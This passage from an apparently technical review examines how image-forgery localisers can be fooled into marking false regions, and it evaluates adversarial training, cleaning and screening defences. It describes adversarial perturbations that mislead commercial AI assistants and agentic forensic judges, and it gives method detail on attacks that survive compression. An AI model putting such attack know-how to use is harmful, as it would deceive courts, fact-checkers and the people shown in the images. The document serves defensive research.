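A court or newsroom can't rely on a tool's published error rate without knowing what processing the picture has been through. The published rates also don't measure how the tool performs on deliberately perturbed pictures.

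### Automated forensic agents

Some newer systems use AI agents to weigh the results of several detectors. Li, Bongini and colleagues built one from seven public detectors, including TruFor, in *Dissecting Agentic Forensics* (2026). For each detector, an auditor agent (a language model that can also read images) looks at the picture, the detector's score and any localisation map. It discards results that aren't credible, such as a face-manipulation score for a picture without faces. A judge agent then weighs the remaining results and gives a verdict.

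Such a system is useful because simply combining the detectors' scores causes many false alarms on authentic pictures. Li, Bongini and colleagues found that all their versions caught nearly all manipulations and differed mainly in how well they rejected false alarms. Using a stronger language model as the judge helped the most.

The filtering could also favour an attacker. The auditor keeps a map if the marks concentrate on a plausible edit and rejects it if they are scattered over natural texture. A well-made false region is compact and covers a plausible object, so it should pass this test. According to the agents' written guide to TruFor, a low overall score doesn't rule out manipulation if the map has a concentrated hot spot in a plausible place. TruFor's developers, however, advise discarding the map when the score is low. An attacker who could shape TruFor's map but not raise its score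 might therefore persuade the agents.

The judge is told to doubt a positive result that no other detector of the same kind of edit supports. This should help against false regions, which mostly do not appear in a second detector's output. For AI-repainted areas, two other localisers in the system can contradict TruFor. For splicing and copy-move edits, TruFor is the only detector, so the judge would have to rely on its own view of the picture. The experiments compared familiar and unfamiliar kinds of pictures and did not include attacked ones, so how the judge would respond to a planted region is an inference.

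An attacker may also be able to mislead the language model directly. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues computed perturbations with PGD on public CLIP models and tested them on commercial assistants, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*. In one example, a barely altered picture of a news event led an assistant to call the event fake. In hundreds of attempts to make assistants misidentify people or accept forbidden images, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%. An agent that examines the picture directly may have the same weakness, so its opinion is not fully independent evidence.

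### The liar's dividend

Because the public knows that convincing fakes exist, people who appear in damaging recordings can deny them more believably. Researchers call this benefit the liar's dividend. A planted region could increase it by giving the denial apparent technical support.

Experiments with warning labels suggest how people might respond. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested labels marking social-media images as AI-generated. The labels reduced belief in true claims with labelled images. They also increased belief in misleading claims with unlabelled, human-made images, perhaps because participants assumed the platform would have labelled anything false.

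Both effects would help someone who plants a false region. A mark on an authentic photograph could make people doubt a true story, and a mark on one harmless object could make the rest of a forged picture seem verified. But this evidence is indirect, because the labels were correct and applied to whole images, and people may dislike AI images for reasons unrelated to forgery. A heatmap that marks one person as pasted in could have a larger or smaller effect.

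It is also unclear how much heatmaps influence trained reviewers. Kuturin and colleagues designed theirs for moderators who have to justify rejecting a photograph, but did not test whether the maps help moderators decide. A direct experiment would show people an authentic, incriminating picture with either a denial alone or a denial supported by a planted heatmap. The difference in belief between the two conditions would measure how much the false region adds to the liar's dividend.

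### How US courts would treat the heatmap

US federal courts already limit general claims that nobody can trust a recording. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) cites two examples. In *United States v. Peterson*, an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration that text messages are easy to fake, because nothing connected it to the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy*, a court reversed a judgment for the defendant, whose lawyer had argued without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". A heatmap that marks the disputed person could supply the specific connection missing in both cases.

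Judges differ on how much support a challenge needs. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) includes a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency. Of the 905 judges who had never faced a deepfake challenge and answered the question, 82% would require some initial showing before looking into a challenge. When asked to describe that showing, 42% mentioned minimal evidence, such as an affidavit or technical evidence that the item is not authentic. Only 3% said they would require expert evidence. Many judges might therefore consider a heatmap enough to start an inquiry.

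The committee has a working draft of a rule for such challenges, Rule 901(c). A party who claims that someone used generative AI to fabricate all or part of an item would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. According to the draft's explanatory note, a witness who vouches for the item would ordinarily not be enough. A planted region could make a genuine photograph harder to use, even if the judge eventually accepts it. Furman reports that the committee doesn't think the rule is needed yet but wants it ready.

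Whether the heatmap itself would have to be reliable depends on how a party presents it. If an expert witness relies on it, existing Rule 702 requires the testimony to rest on sufficient facts or data and reliable methods. The rule doesn't clearly apply when a party submits the output directly or through someone who merely ran the program. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to AI output offered without an expert. The latest draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system works, with exceptions when other proof is convincing, such as validation studies that show a low error rate.

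Such studies would offer limited protection against a planted region because, as in the example with 10,000 pictures, a tool can have a low average error rate and still fail on almost every picture an attacker chooses. Under the draft's note, judges should also consider whether the inputs are sufficient for a valid result, whether someone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the other side has access to the system. Reproducing the output would not expose the attack, since the same perturbed file would produce the same mark every time. Access would help more if the other side also had the original file, because they could compare the detector's maps for the two files.

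The Justice Department opposes the rule. In a comment printed in the agenda book, it argues that giving opposing parties access to a forensic program for independent validation is unworkable. It adds that each laboratory must validate a tool for its own equipment, staff and purpose. That argument suits routine laboratory instruments better than image localisers, whose results can depend on changes to the file that no laboratory can see.

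Rule 707 is not in force. It was published for comment in August 2025, and in June 2026 the committee that oversees the federal court rules sent it back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule would take more than three years to come into effect in any form. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium planned for October 2026 on whether the courts need Rules 707 and 901(c). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project.

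Ontario is taking a different path. A committee there is drafting civil rules on both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and expected to have the text in November 2026 (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

### Recorded cases and cheaper methods

The known demonstrations of planted regions, such as those by Fang and Stamm and by Boato and colleagues, are laboratory experiments. The known court cases involve other problems. Only 15 of the 931 judges in the survey had faced a deepfake challenge, and Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* describes three of the cases. In one, the court rejected an expert report because it came too late. Another was about a zoomed-in clip. In the third, *United States v. Hernandez*, an informant gave prosecutors false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an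 innocent person.

None of these cases involved a planted region, but so few cases don't show that the attack never happens. A successful attack would look like an ordinary detection, so people would find it only if they suspected the detector. In *Hernandez*, the falsity came out only at the informant's sentencing hearing, after the government had dismissed the case against the innocent person.

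Such attacks are also likely to be rare because simpler methods often work. Outside court, someone can just call a picture fake, or run several detectors and publish only the result they like. If seven detectors each wrongly flag 5% of authentic pictures and their errors are independent, at least one will flag a given authentic picture 30% of the time. SPAI alone flagged 42% of the real photographs that Nebioglu and colleagues tested. Passing a photograph through an autoencoder requires no knowledge of the detector, and it made Corvi2023 classify almost any picture as fake.

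These methods are less precise than planting a region. Searching for a favourable detector may fail, and the autoencoder affects the whole picture, so it doesn't direct suspicion at a particular person or object. A gradient or feature attack is still useful for putting a mark in one place on a picture that otherwise looks untouched, but that effort is probably unnecessary for flooding a service or casting general doubt.

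A careful analyst would look for the original file, ask where the picture came from and try other tools rather than rely on one map. These checks should stop many attacks, especially those computed on a single detector. They help less when reviewers have thousands of flagged pictures to check, or when the attacker publishes the heatmap directly to people who have no other tools. A region that only one detector flags is also not a clear sign of an attack, because detectors often disagree about pictures that nobody has attacked.

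## Training the detector on attacked images

Finding the original file or running a second tool can expose a false region, but neither makes the detector harder to fool. Developers can do that with adversarial training, which trains the model on images attacked using its own current weights. This works fairly well for networks that label objects in photographs. For forgery localisers, the best evidence comes from tampered bills, and it covers attacks that make the output map wrong in any way, not attacks that plant a chosen region.

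### The min-max problem and one training step

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small on the worst version of each picture that an attacker could make within the budget:

min over θ: average over pictures of [ max over |δⱼ| ≤ ε: L(f_θ(x + δ), M) ]

Here M is the true mask and L is the per-pixel cross-entropy. The inner maximisation is an attack, and the outer minimisation trains the detector. The attack raises the loss against the true mask without steering the output toward a particular target map.

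Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, give a procedure for networks that label scenes. It needs no change for a segmentation-based localiser, where one training step would go like this:

1. Take a batch of pictures with their true masks and split it in half. Leave the first half alone.
2. Add random noise within ε to the second half, then run a few PGD iterations against the current weights. Each iteration moves the pixel values in the direction that raises the loss against the true mask.
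3. Run both halves through the network and add their losses. The attacked pictures keep their original masks, because the perturbation doesn't change which parts someone edited.
4. Backpropagate the total loss to the weights and update them.

Each training step changes the detector's weights, so the next step has to compute new perturbations. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) points out that using k attack iterations multiplies the computation for training by k + 1. Gu and colleagues cite an overall range of 3 to 30 times for classifiers, and attacks on maps need more iterations than attacks on single labels.

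### What changes when the output is a map

A localiser working on a 512 × 512 picture has 262,144 outputs, compared with one for a real-or-fake classifier, and the attack in step 2 has to push many of them the wrong way at once. Cross-entropy is a poor loss for this. Suppose an edited pixel has a score of 0.9. The derivative of the loss with respect to its logit has magnitude 0.1. Once the attack has pushed the score down to 0.02, the magnitude is 0.98. A pixel that is already wrong therefore influences the perturbation about ten times as much as one that is still right, and the attack wastes its perturbation budget making wrong outputs more wrong.

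An attacker with a target map doesn't have this problem, because each pixel contributes less to the gradient as the detector's output there gets closer to its target. A training attack that only raises the loss may therefore be weaker than the planting attack the detector will face later, given the same number of iterations.

Edited pixels are also rare. In a 512 × 512 picture with a real edit of 40 × 40 pixels, a localiser might score edited pixels 0.9 and untouched ones 0.02. At the start of the attack, the edited pixels would then contribute 1,600 × 0.1 = 160 to the total gradient magnitude at the logits, and the untouched ones 5,211, as in the earlier example of a planted mark. About 97% of the total therefore pushes towards marking untouched areas, which is useful training for a detector that has to resist false regions.

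But developers often give edited pixels extra weight because there are so few of them. If edited and unedited pixels had the same total weight, the edited pixels would account for 83% of the influence on the attack, and the same attack would be aimed mostly at hiding the edit. Weighting chosen for ordinary accuracy could therefore determine which kind of attack the detector learns to resist. This follows from the arithmetic, but no published experiment seems to have tested it.

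Attacked authentic pictures train the detector most directly against false marks, because their true mask is blank and an attack can raise the loss only by adding marks. Leaving them out could make the detector more vulnerable. If every attacked picture in the training set contains an edit, the network might learn to treat the perturbation itself as a sign of editing, and then a little noise on an authentic photograph would be enough to produce marks.

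Croce and colleagues dealt with a similar gap in scene labelling, where researchers commonly leave background pixels out of training and scoring, even though an attacker would target them too. They added a background class so that those pixels count. For a localiser, the background is the untouched area, so a false region on an authentic picture lies entirely inside it.

### Stronger attacks, and the comfort of weak ones

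SegPGD, the attack that Gu and colleagues designed for maps, sorts the pixels at each iteration into those the network still gets right and those it already gets wrong. It multiplies the loss of the first group by 1 − λ and that of the second by λ, where

λ = (t − 1) / 2T

for iteration t out of T. With three iterations, λ is 0, then 1/6, then 1/3. The attack starts by ignoring the pixels it has already fooled and gradually takes them back into account. Ignoring them throughout works less well, because some of them drift back to the right answer.

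SEA, an evaluation built by Croce and colleagues, runs three attacks of 300 iterations each and keeps the most damaging results. The first attack uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a loss whose gradient fades as the prediction for a pixel becomes more wrong. The second leaves misclassified pixels out of the cross-entropy loss. The third does the same but gives more weight to pixels of rare classes. Each attack starts at twice the allowed budget ε, then drops to 1.5ε and finally to ε, because a search that starts at ε sometimes gets stuck.

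These attacks matter because a weak test can make a fragile model look robust. Gu and colleagues trained PSPNet, a scene-labelling network, on Cityscapes with different attacks and tested it at ε = 8/255. The table gives mean IoU, which is averaged over the classes.

| Attack used in training | No attack | 10 PGD iterations | 100 PGD iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| PGD, 3 iterations | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
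| SegPGD, 3 iterations | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| PGD, 7 iterations | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| SegPGD, 7 iterations | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

A developer who tested with ten attack iterations would choose a model trained with three iterations over one trained with seven. At 100 iterations the ranking reverses, and the three-iteration model trained without SegPGD has almost no accuracy left. SegPGD helps a lot when training uses only three iterations, but hardly at all when it uses seven.

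DDC-AT, an earlier adversarial training method for segmentation, is a more extreme example. Gu and colleagues attacked its published PSPNet model for the PASCAL VOC photographs with 100 PGD iterations and still measured a mean IoU of 0.11. SEA reduced this to zero at the same budget. Even at 2/255, SEA cut the share of correctly labelled pixels from 92.8% to 0.2%.

Robust segmentation is possible, though. Croce and colleagues trained a more modern network on the same photographs with two attack iterations. After 50 passes through the data, it labelled 2.6% of pixels correctly at ε = 4/255. When they started from a backbone that others had adversarially trained to recognise objects, and changed nothing else, accuracy rose to 86.7%. Training with five iterations raised it to 88.6%. That network labelled 71.7% of pixels correctly at 8/255 and 92.7% on clean pictures, compared with 93.4% on clean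 pictures for a normally trained network.

Starting from a robust backbone also makes training up to six times faster. It is doubtful that this would help a forgery localiser, because a backbone that resists attacks on object recognition may have learned to ignore the faint detail that localisers need.

### Tampered documents

Adversarial examples came into the training of forgery localisers as a way to get more data. Few forged pictures come with accurate masks, and flipping and rotating those pictures only multiplies them a few times. In *Self-Adversarial Training incorporating Forgery Attention for Image Forgery Localization*, Zhuo, Tan and colleagues (2021) first trained their network normally, then attacked it in every further iteration and trained it on the results, which gave them an endless supply of new examples.

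The self-adversarial training was meant mainly to improve the network's accuracy on ordinary forgeries, though its developers also hoped for some robustness. The hiding attack SEAR later cut the F1 of a localiser called SATFL by 80%. The name suggests that SATFL is this network. If so, self-adversarial training was little help against a determined attacker.

In *Delving into Adversarial Robustness on Document Tampering Localization* (2024), Shao, Qian and colleagues aimed to make document tampering localisers robust to attack. They found most existing localisers vulnerable and showed that adversarial training helps. They also proposed latent manifold adversarial training, a variant that changes how the training attack chooses its perturbation.

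In the standard form, the attack looks for the perturbation that makes the map most wrong according to the true mask. The latent manifold version works on the network's internal features, which for real pictures lie close to a curved surface, the manifold, within the space of possible values. It looks for perturbations that move the features as far as possible from those of the clean pictures. The network then trains on the attacked pictures with the usual localisation loss, so the outer step still uses the true mask. The idea is that an attack guided by features disturbs how the network represents the whole document, whereas one guided only by labels concentrates on errors at individual pixels.

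*Towards Better Robustness Against Natural Corruptions in Document Tampering Localization* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with several others on TSroie, a set of tampered bills with 626 training images and 360 test images. An AI system replaced words in the bills, and people touched up the poorer results in Photoshop. The table gives F1 against the true mask. TRADES adds a penalty when the outputs for the clean and attacked versions of an image differ, and APGD is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

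| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.952 | 0.219 | 0.146 | 0.047 |
| PGD | 0.834 | 0.773 | 0.778 | 0.492 |
| TRADES | 0.929 | 0.347 | 0.428 | 0.376 |
| DDC-AT | 0.899 | 0.680 | 0.690 | 0.260 |
| SegPGD | 0.839 | 0.781 | 0.752 | 0.510 |
| Latent manifold | 0.859 | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.511 |
| Mutual information (the 2025 method) | 0.909 | 0.851 | 0.835 | 0.532 |

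Adversarial training clearly works here. The localiser keeps about half of its F1 under APGD, an attack that makes it useless without such training. The choice of training method matters much less. Latent manifold training beats plain PGD training by 0.04 F1 under PGD and by 0.02 under APGD, where it is level with SegPGD training. Its slightly higher score on clean documents may be more useful.

Every trained model except TRADES also loses far more to APGD than to PGD. The latent manifold method has an F1 above 0.8 under PGD but nearer 0.5 under APGD, so testing with PGD alone would have overstated its robustness. SEA might lower the score further. The main paper gives no value for ε, so readers can't tell how large a perturbation these models withstand or compare them with the street-scene results.

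The method in the last row of the table uses a different kind of attack during training. It measures how similar the features of edited and untouched pixels are, perturbs the picture to make them more similar, and trains the network to separate them again. This suits forensics, because a localiser works by telling the two groups apart. But the calculation averages the features of the edited pixels in each picture, and an authentic picture has none. So the method, as it stands, can't attack authentic pictures during training, though these matter most for planted regions.

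Bills are also easy in some ways and hard in others, because they have little colour or texture and the edited characters cover a tiny share of the page. None of the scores measures how well the same training would work on photographs. As late as June 2025, *Active Adversarial Noise Suppression for Image Forgery Localization* described its defence, which leaves the localiser's weights unchanged, as the first reported for forgery localisation in general.

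### Lessons from defect detection and deepfakes

Factories and hospitals use networks that produce a similar map, with high scores wherever a product or scan looks abnormal. In *PatchGuard*, Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) tried to make these maps robust. This is difficult because the training data usually contains only normal images, so there are no abnormal ones to attack.

Nafez and colleagues solved this by making defects themselves. Their method uses Grad-CAM to find the likely foreground, places a randomly rotated rectangle there, between 5% and 30% of the picture's width and height, and distorts its contents. The rectangle also serves as the true mask. The network, a vision transformer, then trains on normal pictures, artificially damaged ones and attacked versions of both. An extra term in the loss makes each patch draw on information from many other patches, because the researchers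 had noticed that the network lost less accuracy under attack on pictures where it did this.

Nafez and colleagues train their network on an attack that raises the scores of normal pixels and lowers those of abnormal ones, so it is trained against both false marks and missed defects. Normal images, which have blank masks, serve the same purpose as authentic photographs would in training a forgery localiser. On the standard MVTec dataset, 1,000 PGD iterations at ε = 8/255 lowered the network's image-level AUC from 0.88 to 0.71. The same measure for earlier methods, which was as high as 0.999 before the attack, fell to between 0.00 and 0.14. They also report a 68.5% improvement under attack in localisation AUC, which combines both kinds of error.

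This is the closest working example of the training needed to defend against planted regions. The results are encouraging for both blank masks and false marks. However, scratches and tumours are visible, so a robust network can rely on them, whereas a forgery localiser has to use fainter evidence.

*Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations* describes a form of training that takes less computation because it doesn't use gradients to make the perturbation. For each picture, the method samples several edits that a forger might apply, such as recompressing, slightly warping, smoothing the seams, or removing the noise and adding fresh grain. It then trains the detector on the edited picture that raises the classification loss most. The trained detector's scores separated real from fake faces almost perfectly under all these edits, though regraining was the hardest.

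Training on a handful of edits protects more against a forger with ordinary software than against one who has the detector's weights, because those edits cover very little of what a gradient attack can reach. The maps are also a weakness. Exact masks are rare, so the detector learns its maps from softened boxes around faces, and it learns to concentrate its marks on faces whether or not the edit fills the box. An attacker who wants a person's face flagged might only have to change the verdict to "fake", and the map could then mark the face without being attacked separately. This is an inference, but it shows why a robust verdict is not enough.

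Training a detector on known edits can give it only narrow protection. Shao and colleagues' document localiser, trained on JPEGs of quality 95, had an F1 of 0.953 at that quality, but this fell to 0.364 at quality 75 and to zero under moderate noise.

### The cost in accuracy, and the fate of faint traces

On clean bills, latent manifold training lowered F1 from 0.95 to 0.86, and plain PGD training lowered it to 0.83. On clean MVTec pictures, PatchGuard's AUC was 0.88, while all the earlier methods that train without attacks scored 0.98 or more. Both losses are much larger than the one Croce and colleagues saw on PASCAL VOC, where accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

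A likely reason is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore anything an attacker could change within the budget, and forensic traces are mostly that faint. Suppose an authentic patch and a forged one show the same thing, and their pixel values differ by at most eight brightness levels. With a budget of four levels, an attacker can turn either of them into the patch halfway between. The localiser has to label that patch the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. No training method can avoid this, so a localiser that is robust to a budget of ε has to ignore every trace smaller than 2ε and use whatever larger evidence remains.

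Adversarial training may not work for whole-image detectors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, adversarially trained four detectors of generated pictures, and most results were close to chance. CNNSpot's accuracy on clean pictures fell from 99.9% to 50.6% after PGD training on one collection. The exceptions did no better on attacked pictures. UnivFD, which uses CLIP, kept 95.5% accuracy on clean pictures after TRADES training but got every picture wrong under a PGD attack at 8/255.

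Zhang and colleagues checked that having only two labels wasn't the problem. The same network architecture learned to tell dogs from cats under adversarial training, but with generated pictures its features carried almost no information about the label throughout. They describe the features of clean, attacked, real and fake pictures as entangled. They conclude that the field needs another kind of defence, and propose one that doesn't retrain the detector.

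They also report results for starting from an already robust backbone, a shortcut that worked very well for object segmentation. Replacing UnivFD's CLIP encoder with one adversarially fine-tuned on general pictures lowered its accuracy from 98.8% to 81.0% on clean images, and its accuracy under PGD was 3.4%. The comparison is a little harsh because the encoder was trained with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 but tested at 8/255. Still, the result fits the suspicion that robustness learned for recognizing objects helps little with detecting traces.

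Why, then, did the document localisers not collapse? Replaced text may leave larger traces than a generator does, the true mask gives the network far more to learn from than a single label, and the undisclosed budget may have been small. The tests on compressed documents suggest what the training did:

| Training | No compression | JPEG quality 95 | JPEG quality 85 | JPEG quality 75 | Sent through WeChat |
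|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.952 | 0.569 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.469 |
| PGD | 0.834 | 0.794 | 0.672 | 0.633 | 0.451 |
| Latent manifold | 0.859 | 0.809 | 0.807 | 0.807 | 0.657 |

The ordinary localiser seems to depend on traces that mild compression wipes out, while the latent manifold localiser uses traces that survive it better. The latent manifold localiser's F1 is about 0.09 lower on untouched files but far higher on files saved again as JPEGs, which include most pictures that reach a fact-checker. For a laboratory that receives original camera files, the ordinary localiser would be the better choice unless the laboratory expects attacks.

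### Whether the protection covers planted regions

Training on attacks that have no target map should, in principle, also protect against attacks that plant a false region. The perturbation that plants the region is one of those within the budget. If the detector's loss against the true mask stays low for every perturbation within the budget, it stays low for that one, so the predicted map stays close to the true mask and the false region can't appear.

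Training on attacked images has to reach a very low loss before it rules out a false region. An untouched pixel reaches a score of 0.5 when its loss reaches log 2, or 0.69. Flagging a region of 40 × 40 pixels therefore takes a summed loss of about 1,109, which is only 0.004 per pixel in a 512 × 512 picture. A localiser that gives every pixel of an authentic picture a score of 0.02 has an average loss of 0.020, and the false region would raise it to 0.024. Training could therefore bring the attacked loss down to a level that looks excellent and still let an attacker get one person in the picture flagged.

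Published robustness scores leave even more room for false regions. The PASCAL VOC model that Croce and colleagues trained with five iterations labels 88.6% of pixels correctly at ε = 4/255. The other 11.4%, some of which were wrong before any attack, could hold five false regions of the size Boato and colleagues planted. For the latent manifold localiser, an F1 of 0.51 could mean either that APGD hid two thirds of each edit or that the localiser still marks the whole edit, along with a false area almost twice its size.

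The argument also holds only if the training attack finds the worst perturbation. Three or seven iterations often don't find it, and an attacker working on one picture can run thousands. The argument also covers only the pictures in the training set. Robustness usually carries over in part to new pictures, but an attacker can try several photographs and keep one on which the attack works.

The benefit of this training may also depend on size. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) found that models trained with SEA's attacks protect large objects better than small ones. This is a clear weakness against hiding attacks, because many edits are small. The implication for planted regions is less clear, because the false region is small but its pixels belong to the untouched area, which is usually the largest part of the image.

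The argument covers only attacks that stay within the limit on pixel changes used in training. Croce and colleagues train with changes of up to four brightness levels, and Gu and colleagues with up to eight. The feature attack by Rozsa and colleagues changes some pixel values by much more than that, and Fang and Stamm's generator has no fixed limit. Those attacks were mostly aimed at consistency-based tools, which have no trained map, so adversarial training would have to protect the features of patches instead. No published method appears to do this.

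Almost no one has measured how adversarial training affects attacks that aim for a chosen map. Croce and colleagues show one photograph, attacked at 2/255 to turn the whole label map into grass or sky. The ordinary network's map changed completely, while the adversarially trained network's map barely changed, even though its training included no targeted attacks. This supports the argument, but only for an attack within half the perturbation budget used in training and a target that covers the entire picture. Nafez and colleagues count false marks but don't measure where they fall. The tests on bills use tampered documents and score the detector's output against the true mask.

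The test suggested earlier for ordinary localisers would also suit an adversarially trained one. It would try to force compact target maps onto authentic photographs, using several perturbation budgets and at least several hundred iterations per picture. An ordinary white-box attack would already be adaptive, because the defence is in the weights. The ordinary version of the same localiser should be tested in the same way, with JPEG copies of every picture, to show whether any gain comes from resisting the attack or from being less sensitive overall. On present evidence, adversarial training probably forces an attacker to use a larger perturbation or accept a less exact region, and it would be unwise to rely on it for more.

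## Cleaning, screening and cross-checking suspect images

A laboratory that can't retrain its localiser can still clean a picture before analysing it, screen it for signs of an attack, or compare the localiser's map with other evidence. Researchers have tested cleaning and screening on forgery localisers, but only against attacks that hide an edit or make the map less accurate overall.

### Compression, blur and noise

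The simplest way to clean an image is ordinary image processing. JPEG represents each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a mixture of wave patterns, divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result. With a strength of 13 and a step of 10, it stores 1, which decodes to 10. A perturbation that raises the strength to 14.5 has no effect, because JPEG still stores 1. One that raises it to 15.5 is amplified, because JPEG stores 2, which decodes to 20. Blurring and shrinking average neighbouring pixels, so upward and downward changes partly cancel. Adding noise doesn't cancel the perturbation, and random changes barely moved the logit in the earlier single-output example.

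The same processing damages the traces of real edits. *OCBI* (2026) reports that JPEG compression lowered the F1 of a localiser called Co-Transformers on CASIAv1 from 0.74 to 0.70 at quality 90, 0.61 at quality 70 and 0.49 at quality 50. Halving the picture's size lowered it to 0.63. Wu and colleagues saw similar losses on instruction-based edits, with F1 falling more than their other measures.

How much accuracy a localiser loses depends on the kind of processing. The localiser in *Order within Chaos* (2026) lost more under JPEG compression and added noise than under mild blur. It compares the fine texture of different areas, and blur weakens that texture everywhere but can leave the contrast between areas intact. Strong blur is worse because it removes the traces along an edit's border, according to *A Unified Framework for Image Manipulation Localization Under Multi-Type Weak Supervision*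 (2026). A localiser then outlines the edit less accurately, even if it still finds part of it.

Processing an attacked image recovers little of the lost localisation accuracy. In *Active Adversarial Noise Suppression for Image Forgery Localization*, Peng, Tan and colleagues tried JPEG compression, resizing, added noise and median filtering at various strengths. F1 barely improved against FGSM at any strength. It improved moderately against Carlini-Wagner but stayed well below its original level. In *ForensicsSAM*, the same group later tested processing on localisers attacked at ε = 8/255. The table gives average F1 over ten forgery datasets.

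| Localiser | No attack | Attacked | Attacked, then JPEG | Then noise | Then blur | Then resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSAM | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| SAFIRE | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| FakeShield | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

Blur helped most for two of the three localisers, but it never restored the original score. The scores on attacked images may also be inflated, because the paper uses a "permuted" F1. This metric normally counts an inverted mask as correct, so even a blank map gets some credit. If 15% of a picture's pixels are edited, a blank map scores 0.26.

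FGSM may resist processing better than Carlini-Wagner because it uses its whole perturbation allowance, while Carlini-Wagner looks for the smallest change that works. In the single-output example, a perturbation of one brightness level raised the logit from −4 to +1.9, and one of two levels raised it to +7.8. If blur halved each perturbation, the smaller one would leave the logit at −1.1 and the mark would disappear, but the larger one would leave it at +1.9 and the mark would remain. An attacker can therefore prepare for processing by pushing the scores well past the threshold.

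An attacker can also include the processing in the optimisation. In each iteration, they would compute the gradient on several copies of the picture, each compressed or resized differently, and average the results. JPEG's rounding has no usable gradient, but the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation, as watermark designers already do in training.

A planted region is easier to remove by cleaning than a hidden edit is to recover. Recovering a hidden edit requires removing the perturbation while preserving the trace the edit left. An authentic photograph has no such trace, so even heavy processing gives the right map once the false mark is gone. But a mark's disappearance is only weak evidence that it was planted, because cleaning can also remove the marks of real edits.

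Social networks process uploads in ways similar to cleaning, so a planted region may have to survive some cleaning before an analyst sees it. Boato and colleagues did not test this.

A generative model can clean more thoroughly by rebuilding the whole image, for instance by adding noise and then removing it. These methods come from object classification, where only the visible content matters. In forensics they could do more harm than the attack, because some detectors classify most real photographs as fake after an autoencoder has processed them.

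### A learned counter-perturbation

Peng and colleagues aimed to remove the attack from an image while keeping the traces of manipulation. Their Adversarial Noise Suppression Module is a network that computes a counter-perturbation for each image. The analyst adds this to the image and runs the unchanged localiser on the result. Peng and colleagues called it the first such defence, although Shao and colleagues had published one for documents in 2024.

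Training has two stages, and the localiser's weights stay fixed in both. The first stage realigns the features:

1. Take a forged picture and a copy attacked with FGSM.
2. Run the attacked copy through the module and add the counter-perturbation.
3. Run the original and the cleaned copy through the localiser, and record the features from its middle layers.
4. Convert each feature channel into weights that add up to 1 across the picture, and measure how much the two sets of weights differ using KL divergence.
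5. Update the module to reduce that difference.

The results depend on which layer is aligned. For a localiser called CoDE, aligning early layers restored 42% of the original F1 under FGSM. Aligning middle layers restored 91% and late layers 93%, but aligning late layers did more damage to unattacked images. Training the module to restore the original pixels instead of the features recovered 51% of the F1.

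The second stage trains the module to restore the mask. The module processes both attacked and unattacked forgeries, and training pulls the resulting maps towards the mask that the localiser gave for the original picture. Peng and colleagues used this mask instead of the true one so that the module would learn to undo attacks rather than improve the localiser on its training pictures. For OSN, adding the second stage raised the share of F1 recovered under FGSM from 89% to 99%. The second stage alone recovered 43%.

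Peng and colleagues trained the module only on FGSM attacks, then tested it against six kinds of attack on four localisers. Most attacks used budgets between 1/255 and 3/255. The table shows F1 on CASIAv1 before and after cleaning.

| Localiser | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSN | 0.51 → 0.48 | 0.20 → 0.54 | 0.13 → 0.49 | 0.10 → 0.50 |
| MVSS-Net | 0.43 → 0.45 | 0.17 → 0.50 | 0.08 → 0.45 | 0.18 → 0.45 |
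| CoDE | 0.72 → 0.68 | 0.17 → 0.78 | 0.03 → 0.70 | 0.11 → 0.68 |

This is a much better recovery than ordinary processing gives. When the module cleaned unattacked pictures, the four localisers still kept between 94% and 99% of their original F1 across four datasets.

The results for FGSM are suspiciously good, with all three localisers in the table scoring higher on the attacked and cleaned pictures than on the originals. This is probably because FGSM uses the true mask to compute its perturbation, so the noise contains information about where the edit is, which a module trained on thousands of such patterns could learn to extract. The Carlini-Wagner attack is designed to produce a blank map and doesn't use the true mask. After cleaning, the scores against it are almost the same as for unattacked pictures. Someone planting a region would not need the true mask either, so the Carlini-Wagner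 column is the better guide to what the module can do.

Every picture in these tests contained a forgery, so the scores can't show whether the module removes a false mark from an authentic photograph or sometimes adds one.

### Screening for attacked pictures

The suppression module changes every picture, attacked or not. *ForensicsSAM* (August 2025) describes a localiser that first checks the picture for adversarial perturbation and makes corrections only if it detects any.

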